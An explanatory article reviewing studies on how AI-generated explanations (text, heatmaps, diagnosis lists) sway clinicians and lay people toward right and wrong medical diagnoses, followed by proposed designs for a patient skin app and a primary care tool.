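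Other adjustments weakened the result. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar factors, the advantage over no AI was 15.1 points, but the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.081). They report the 7.0-point figure, with the same interval, for two different comparisons, so at least one is probably a mistake. After they adjusted for text length and time spent, the advantage over the short answer shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment may remove too much, since the formats differ partly in length.

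### Why the list did badly

Radiologists who saw the list usually gave its first diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues had some reason to expect the list to help, because doctors learn to write down several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on the first one too early.

The suggested explanation comes from research by Fischhoff and others on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. People who see a detailed fault tree tend to assume it covers nearly everything, and they underestimate the causes it leaves out. A list of five diseases may likewise lead a radiologist to choose among the five instead of thinking of a sixth. This is dangerous when the right answer is not on the list, as in the melanoma case.

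This could explain why radiologists stayed within the list, but not why they so often chose the first item. The ranking might explain that, or the list's mistakes may have been more tempting. "Metastatic carcinoma" is wrong for a woman with metastatic melanoma, but close enough that many radiologists might have written it unaided. We would need to know how often the radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnoses to tell influence from coincidence. Spitzer and colleagues also attribute the list's failure to a lack of explicit reasoning for each disease, but the printed list gives reasons for and against all five diseases.

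### Chest X-rays with text, a heatmap or both

In 2024, Kayser and colleagues looked more closely at wrong advice by testing their chest X-ray system on 85 medical students and doctors, most of them from the UK or Romania. All had some training in reading chest X-rays and had to pass a short test with three X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. The researchers chose this group because people with some training know enough not to depend wholly on an AI but might still want its help.

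Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with text, with a heatmap, or with both. The suggestion was a single finding, such as pneumonia, which participants rated as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every condition. The same classifier made all the suggestions, but the researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that experience with one wouldn't carry over to the next. The researchers also doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants.

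This task makes over-reliance easy to measure because participants decide only whether the suggested finding is present. Anyone who answers incorrectly when the AI's suggestion is wrong has therefore agreed with the AI. The primary care physicians could switch to a third diagnosis, which could have hidden deference among them.

Three radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can score well on this scale. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, but the explanation described features relevant to such bleeding. This explanation resembles GPT-4V's texts about the dysplastic nevus.

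Over all the cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues separated right suggestions from wrong ones and good explanations from poor ones:

| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Accuracy with text was 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap and 7.3 lower than with both |
| Wrong | Largely correct | Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with text than with no explanation |
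| Right | Poor | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a heatmap and 5.7 higher than with both |
| Right with a good explanation, or wrong with a poor one | | Accuracy with both was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 higher than with text |

Text explanations made participants agree with the AI slightly more often, 67.3 per cent of the time compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. This helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The lay people responded similarly to text explanations about moles.

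Poor heatmaps served as a warning, but poor text did not. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated heatmaps that made less medical sense as more useful. For instance, red over the shoulder would suggest that a classifier has no good grounds for diagnosing pneumonia. But poor text usually still reads like a radiologist's report, because the generator learned from such reports.

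Participants nevertheless ranked the AI with text explanations first on average and the AI with heatmaps last, below the one with no explanation. They also thought the heatmap version was 17 per cent less accurate than the text version, though the two were equally accurate. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain their reliance on text, because they spent longer on each X-ray when the AI gave text explanations (42.8 seconds) than when it gave none (36.0 seconds).

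The combination of text and heatmap looks promising, but its clearest benefit came in cases where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the diagnosis. A hospital can't restrict explanations to those cases without first knowing which diagnoses are right. Kayser and colleagues also selected cases to cover the range of explanation quality evenly, so misleading combinations may be more or less common in practice. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the benefit of the combination in the matching cases remained significant, but some other effects did not.

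Visual aids can also mislead. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes another experiment in which radiologists and other physicians seemed to rely too much on an AI that pointed to a specific area of an X-ray. A mark in a plausible place may be as persuasive as a plausible sentence. Heatmaps may have helped Kayser's participants because a wrong heatmap often looks wrong.

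### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

A newer study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, comes closer to how a radiologist might consult a current chatbot. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a team at Seoul National University Hospital asked ten readers to diagnose 100 chest cases, which included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. According to RT Medical, an imaging vendor, the readers first worked alone, then received a language model's suggestion and its reasons, and chose from a set of possible diagnoses.

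The team used a strong setup, in which GPT-5 worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right in 76 per cent of cases, and a weak one, in which GPT-4o read the images itself and was right in 27 per cent. Much of the difference may come from the descriptions rather than the newer model, because describing a scan well is a large part of diagnosing it.

With better reasons, readers rejected correct suggestions less often (odds ratio 0.79) but accepted wrong ones more often (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio of 1.71 would, for example, raise a 30 per cent chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 42 per cent.

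In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma and described a well-defined nodule with strong enhancement on the CT scan. Its rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with a rationale that scored 5. Three of five readers had been wrong at first, but all five then chose the right answer.

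The team did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so differences between the cases may explain part of this effect. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for well, and readers are more likely to choose it anyway. Still, the study provides no evidence that better rationales help readers tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

More expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), which would cut the same 30 per cent chance to about 19 per cent. They may also gain less from correct ones. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in a study of brain MRI by Schramm and colleagues (*Radiology*, May 2026), help from a language model improved less experienced readers' accuracy most and expert neuroradiologists' accuracy only marginally. Less experienced readers, whom a hospital would most want to help with such a tool, may therefore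 also be the most likely to accept its errors.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Spitzer's radiologists did best with the longest reasoning. Kayser's participants gained nothing overall from text and lost accuracy when the AI was wrong, and the primary care physicians showed no clear benefit from text. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Primary care physicians | Spitzer and colleagues | Kayser and colleagues |
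|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name a skin disease from a photograph | Name a disease from a scan and a short history | Judge whether one suggested finding is present |
| Accuracy without AI | 11.5% | About 62 to 68% | Not measured |
| Source of the diagnosis | A separate classifier | The explainer itself | A classifier that shares its image features with the text generator |
| Same diagnoses in every format | Yes | No | Yes |
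| Text compared with | A label and a confidence score | A shorter text | A label |
| People per format | About 20 to 25 | 23 to 30 | 85 |

(The range for the radiologists follows from the other figures. The step-by-step group must have scored at least 73.9 per cent, and it scored below GPT-4's own 80 per cent. The radiologists without AI were 12.2 points lower.)

Some of the disagreement may be chance. The interval for the primary care physicians is wide and includes a gain of up to 4.4 points from text, and Spitzer's interval for step-by-step reasoning compared with the short answer starts at a gain of 0.3 points. A benefit of two or three points in both settings would fit both results. Neither experiment had enough people per format to detect an effect that small.

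The best-supported explanation for the rest is that Spitzer's prompt changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. When asked for its reasoning, GPT-4 gave the radiologists one more correct diagnosis in 20, which alone could account for more than half of their advantage over the short answer. The other two experiments held the diagnoses fixed, so written reasons could help only by changing how people used the same advice, and they brought no clear overall benefit in either experiment.

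The results may also differ because the studies compared different things. If any written reason makes readers more trusting, adding a text to a label would have a large effect, but lengthening the text from 63 words to 189 would have a small one. That would explain why Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong advice equally often in the short and step-by-step formats, while Kayser's participants agreed with wrong suggestions more often when a fairly accurate text accompanied them. This is a guess, because no group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment saw a diagnosis without any text.

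The usual explanation is skill. Columbia DBMI writes that the pull of fluent text fades "sharply, though not completely, with clinical training". The Seoul result supports this, and Spitzer's radiologists were more expert than Kayser's students and junior doctors. But Kayser's participants also had clinical training, and text still swayed them, which fits "not completely" better than "sharply". Comparing the two groups also can't isolate the effect of skill, because their tasks differed too. Typing the name of a disease takes more independent thought than agreeing or disagreeing with a suggestion, which could make readers at any skill level less easily swayed.

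The type of case may also explain the difference. GPT-4's steps largely restated the patient's history, which a radiologist could check in a few seconds against the description on the screen. The primary care physicians had no history, only a photograph and a claim about what it showed. Reasons may be more useful when they refer to facts the reader can look up than when they describe visual features such as a shade of red. However, Kayser's participants also had some information about the patient, and text still misled them. No experiment has varied only the patient's history.

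Kayser's experiment is stronger evidence than its age suggests about how written reasons affect readers when the AI is wrong. It had 24 X-rays with wrong suggestions, which gives about 510 judgements for each kind of explanation, compared with four cases and 92 judgements for Spitzer's step-by-step reasoning. Kayser's text generator was much less capable than a current language model, but a more capable one would probably write more convincing reasons for its wrong diagnoses, and readers in Seoul accepted wrong diagnoses most often when the reasons were convincing.

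## When to show an explanation, and what it should say

If convincing explanations lead readers to accept wrong diagnoses, a designer can change when the explanations appear, what they contain or who sees them. Researchers have run the most experiments on timing.

### The user's judgement first, or the AI's

Asking users for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A user who has already written "nevus" can compare it with the AI's "melanoma".

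Xu and colleagues found more deferential participants among those who saw the AI's advice first. The average increase for lay people was 8.4 percentage points. For physicians who read text it was 19.0 points, but only 12.1 after adjustment for age, experience and other factors. These are the adjusted increases:

| Advice | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | +9.7 (p = 0.096) | −0.2 (p = 0.978) |
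| Heatmap | +9.9 (p = 0.084) | +9.9 (p = 0.198) |
| Similar images | +9.8 (p = 0.067) | +9.0 (p = 0.412) |
| Text | +7.4 (p = 0.170) | +12.1 (p = 0.150) |

None of these results is significant on its own. But the four lay results come from different people, and all four are increases. A rough pooling gives an increase of about 9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4 to 15, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The same pooling for physicians gives about 8 points, with an interval that includes zero.

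The physicians' result for text is only two points above their result for heatmaps, and most of them would have counted as deferential on this task even if they had ignored the AI. The figures therefore don't support Xu's statement, quoted by Columbia DBMI, that text shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians.

Final accuracy hardly differed between the two orders. Lay people who judged first scored 0.5 points higher (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who judged first scored 2.0 points lower (−9.1 to 5.0). Deference could still have risen when the AI came first, because the AI was wrong on only two of the twelve moles. If an extra 8.4 per cent of people each lost one right answer in twelve, average accuracy would fall by 0.7 points, too little for the experiment to detect. Xu and colleagues overstate their results by calling them "clear evidence"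 for human-first work, but the similar averages don't show that AI-first work is harmless.

Spitzer and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that explanations may work best early in the diagnostic process. They cite *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), in which 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking questions. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. A second group gave a diagnosis and then saw which others they could not yet rule out. Accuracy was 69 per cent with the early list, 65 per cent with the late one and 63 per cent with none.

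Only the early list was significantly better than no list. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not test the two lists against each other, and the four-point gap between them could easily be chance. Unlike an AI's verdict, the lists held 17 diagnoses on average, in random order and without reasons, and always included the right one. The trial therefore supports reminding doctors early of what a patient might have, but it doesn't show what happens when the early suggestion is a single wrong diagnosis with a persuasive argument.

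A trial with a language model had results similar to those of Xu and colleagues. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who consulted it first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after consulting it. The difference between 85 and 82 per cent could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, AI-first physicians did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026). However, the AI alone outscored the physicians, so following it usually helped, and Everett and colleagues did not report separately on the cases it got wrong.

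The order also affects the AI. In the human-first version, physicians pasted their own answers in with the case, and the transcripts suggested that GPT-4 drew on those answers despite an instruction to analyse the case independently first. A second opinion obtained this way partly repeats the physician's own. The software should therefore obtain the AI's diagnosis before the AI sees the physician's answer, and hide that diagnosis from the physician until she has committed to her own.

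Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured anchoring on images. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pieces of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A common measure of how far advice moves someone is

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. An expert who first says 40 per cent, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has a $w$ of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one, and more when time was short.

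Moving halfway towards independent advice is often sensible, so that result alone doesn't show bad judgement. It is more worrying that wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Since the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, the study can't show whether writing one down just before seeing the AI's would have protected them. It does suggest that such protection would matter most in a busy clinic, where an extra step is least welcome.

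### Stating uncertainty or declining to answer

There is less evidence for changing what an explanation says. The most popular proposal is to state uncertainty. Xu tells Columbia DBMI that a health AI should sometimes be able to say "You should not rely heavily on this answer". In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pool earlier studies of clinicians who worked with language models and recommend interfaces that make uncertainty visible.

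A warning helps only if it appears more often when the diagnosis is wrong. The language model's confidence is a poor basis for warnings because it tracked accuracy badly in the tests with swapped X-ray reports. The classifier's score is a better basis if developers have checked it. They can sort held-back images by score, measure how often the classifier was right in each band, and show users that rate. The software can also withhold a diagnosis below some threshold.

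Suppose a classifier is right on 850 of 1,000 photographs, but on only 120 of the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. If it gives no answer for those 200, it avoids 80 of its 150 errors but also withholds 120 correct answers. It is then right on 730 of the remaining 800, or 91 per cent. The other 70 errors all have higher scores, so they appear without a warning, and users who have learned that the software withholds uncertain answers may put more trust in the answers it does give, including these errors.

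A milder option is to keep the diagnosis and drop only the reasons. The lay results of Xu and colleagues offer little support for it. On average, text beat a label alone whenever the AI was accurate enough to be worth consulting, so a label alone was never the best choice. If those effects hold for individual cases, software that is too unsure to give reasons is too unsure to give a diagnosis. (A designer who cares more about missed melanomas than about average accuracy might still decide otherwise.)

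Neither Xu and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues, who call for research on measuring uncertainty in language models, varied how they worded uncertainty in their experiments. In the closest test, the first melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, notes on the strength of the evidence left clinicians' trust almost unchanged, so a useful warning may have to be much blunter. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, proposes the right trial, which would compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty.

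### Text limited to measured features

If the explainer is limited to what software has measured, it has much less room to invent findings. Measurements also help make explanations less vague. "The two halves do not match" is true of most moles, but a number can show how asymmetric a mole is.

The number needs a comparison, though. A patient can't interpret an asymmetry score of 11.69, from the example report by Zheng and colleagues, and from "severe" she learns only that the score is above a cutoff somebody chose. From "more uneven than 70 in 100 harmless moles", she would learn that 30 in 100 harmless moles are at least as uneven. The ABCDE rule lacks this threshold, which would have considerably weakened the case that the dysplastic nevus was malignant.

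The dermatologists who reviewed the system by Zheng and colleagues also thought it could help track lesions over time. Repeating a measurement after three months could show evolution, the warning sign that a single photograph cannot capture. However, a difference in lighting or angle might look like a change in the lesion.

An explanation limited to measurements is incomplete. The system by Zheng and colleagues doesn't measure differential structure, for example, and a reader may assume that a sign missing from the text is also missing from the skin. The measurements also don't establish what the classifier responded to, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether readers catch more errors with such reports. The best evidence for a restricted vocabulary is still the second experiment by Chanda and colleagues, in which dermatologists gained 2.8 points from reasons taken from an approved list.

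### Reasons against the diagnosis

GPT-4V was prompted only for reasons in favour of the label. An explanation that also gave reasons against it might have included the mole's fairly even colour, which is expected of a nevus. Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians such conflicting features when their diagnosis differs from the AI's.

The system tested by Everett and colleagues similarly compared its diagnoses with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised both. In the human-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after this exchange and fell in 12. The gain is encouraging, but the AI's diagnoses alone may explain it. Comparison with the AI-first group can't isolate the effect of the criticism, because that group not only had the criticism as an option but also worked in a different order. In the list format tested by Spitzer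 and colleagues, the printed example gave reasons for and against all five diagnoses, yet radiologists still usually followed the first one when it was wrong.

An explainer that can argue for any diagnosis can presumably also argue against any diagnosis. If its objections are equally good whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, readers will trust every diagnosis a little less. Suppose objections reduced both effects of text on lay people by a quarter. The loss when the AI is wrong would shrink from 21.1 to 15.8 points, but the gain when it is right would shrink from 13.4 to 10.1, and the average gain at 83.3 per cent accuracy would fall from 7.7 to 5.7. Objections are worth including only if they lower acceptance of wrong diagnoses more than acceptance of right ones, and a trial should measure whether they do.

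### Checks before the text appears

Other safeguards don't depend on the reader. Before displaying an explanation, software could run a label swap and withhold the text if the explainer produces an equally strong argument for the opposite diagnosis. It could replace the photograph and check whether the reasons change. It could also compare the text with the label, which would have caught the X-ray report that described a pneumothorax under a diagnosis of atelectasis.

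A person or a language model must judge whether two lists of reasons are equally good, and a language model may overrate fluent prose as much as a patient does. A cruder check avoids this problem by having the explainer diagnose the image without seeing the classifier's label and raising an alarm if the two diagnoses differ. This could cause many false alarms. In Lynch's test, GPT-6 Astra would have set off the alarm on at least a third of the older network's correct diagnoses.

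If an explanation fails the check, the software should give a warning or no answer. It should not keep generating explanations until one passes, because that would select the most convincing text available for every diagnosis, including the wrong ones. Readers in Seoul accepted wrong suggestions most readily when the reasons were good.

Asadi and colleagues report the best result for any such check. In heart imaging, the check stopped a system from describing missing images. Missing images are easier to detect than a real photograph with a wrong label, and the result doesn't show how readers behave when some explanations are withheld.

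### Different displays for different users

Xu and colleagues call a single design for everyone "potentially hazardous". For the public, they suggest presenting results as preliminary information, and perhaps replacing text with similar images, which they expect to encourage comparison instead of passive acceptance. Their results only weakly support this. When the AI was wrong, similar images reduced lay people's accuracy less than text did, but more than a label alone did. One likely reason is that every image had the predicted label. Showing the closest melanomas beside the closest harmless moles would let users compare the two diagnoses, but the experiment did not test this.

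Zewe reports that the research team has a simpler idea for clinicians, who would give their own diagnosis first and then use the AI to point out other conditions worth considering. Written reasons would be optional. The case for leaving them out by default is modest. They brought primary care physicians no clear benefit and take time to read, and a physician who wants them can ask. Dermatologists and radiologists may be different, since both gained from written reasons in at least one experiment.

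Xu and colleagues would go further and adapt the display to how much each user defers to the AI, for instance by arranging a second human opinion when the AI substantially changes someone's mind. To identify users who defer too readily, the software needs cases with known answers on which the AI was wrong. The mole experiment had only two such cases per person, and a patient with one mole provides none.

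When to show an explanation and what it should say depend on how explanations affect safety and clinical decisions, which studies seldom measure. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counted 33 studies that tested whether clinicians understood an explanation, 25 of them with positive results. Only six examined safety. Two of these had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Another 2026 review, *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, covers 20 studies, none of which tested whether explanations changed clinical decisions.

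### A skin app for patients

The two designs that follow combine these proposals. They are illustrations, and no trial has shown that either combination works.

The most dangerous mistake for a patient's app is to call a melanoma harmless. Suppose a man photographs a mole that is in fact a melanoma, and the classifier returns "nevus" with a high score. A display like the one in the experiment would give him that word and three or four reasons to believe it. A more careful app would take him through these steps:

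| Step | What he sees |
|---|---|
| Before the photograph | "Has this mole grown, changed colour or bled?" He answers that it has grown since the spring. |
| Photograph | A request for another picture if the first is blurred, badly lit or failed to upload. |
| Result | "This photo shows no clear sign of melanoma, but you said the mole has grown. Please have a doctor look at it." |
| Details, if he opens them | How uneven the border and colour are compared with harmless moles, and the closest pictures of both melanomas and harmless moles. |
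| Summary for the visit | What he noticed, what the app measured, what remains uncertain and what he might ask. |

The human-first step asks for observations because lay people can provide those, even if they can't contribute much of a diagnosis. His answer about growth overrides the classifier, whose score can lead the app to advise seeing a doctor but never to advise against it. The result screen contains no argument that the mole is harmless. The summary follows Xu's suggestion to Columbia DBMI that such tools should prepare patients for a conversation with their doctor. If the classifier's score had been low, the result would have read "This app can't judge this mole", with the same advice.

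The extra question sends more people with harmless moles to a doctor. Among 1,000 users, 10 of whom have a melanoma, a classifier that is right for 85 per cent of melanomas and 85 per cent of harmless moles would miss one or two melanomas and correctly clear about 840 harmless moles. If one in ten people with a harmless mole reports a change, the question leads to another 84 visits. If half the people with a missed melanoma report a change, it catches on average fewer than one more cancer, or roughly one for every 110 extra visits. Many people would accept that trade-off, though the doctors who have to find the appointments might not.

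The design fails when a melanoma hasn't visibly changed and the classifier is wrong with high confidence. The app can then only state how many melanomas it misses and ask for a new photograph in a few weeks, and some users will stop reading at "no clear sign".

When the classifier makes the opposite error and labels the dysplastic nevus "melanoma", the user sees only "A doctor should look at this mole", not the diagnosis or the sentence about the two halves. The visit is still unnecessary, but he hasn't read three reasons to believe he has cancer, so the doctor doesn't have to persuade him otherwise.

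### A tool for a primary care clinic

Suppose that in the clinic, the photograph shows a cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which can look like eczema, and the classifier labels it atopic dermatitis. The physician first enters her own diagnoses, atopic dermatitis and then psoriasis, and her plan to prescribe a steroid cream. The classifier has already run, without access to her answer.

The screen now shows "atopic dermatitis" and how often the classifier is right at that score. The physician has made the same diagnosis, and both are wrong. Adaptive designs like those Xu and colleagues describe would help least here, because they save the detailed evidence for disagreements. The agreement will also feel like confirmation to the physician, although the same appearance may have misled both.

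The tool should therefore always show a second line that reads "Also consider: cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, fungal infection". The line doesn't rank the diagnoses or argue for them, much like the lists that helped general practitioners in the trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, except that she sees it after committing to an answer. Next to lymphoma, the tool notes that a rash that persists despite treatment may need a biopsy. She may still prescribe the cream, but she has a reason to book a follow-up.

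In another version of the case, she suspects lymphoma from the start and plans a biopsy, but the classifier's output is "atopic dermatitis". The tool gives reasons on both sides, limited to measured features, and leaves the biopsy in her plan. If she tries to cancel it, the tool prompts her to get a colleague's opinion first. Many specialists say they would let AI advice prompt a biopsy but not deter one. In a survey cited in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76 per cent of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if an AI classified a seemingly benign lesion as malignant. If the AI classified a suspicious lesion as benign, 73 per cent said they would be no less likely to take one. These are stated intentions, and a tired primary care physician at the end of a clinic may behave differently.

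Entering a diagnosis first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, human-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the six participants who had departed from the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds (p = 0.016). At 20 such cases a day, that would add between 19 and 31 minutes, although the trial's written cases were long and a rash might take less time.

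In return, the clinic would have a record of every physician's answer before and after the advice. Once biopsies and follow-up visits had established the diagnoses, it could count how often its physicians had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. It could also turn on the explanatory text for half of them to see whether that number rose.
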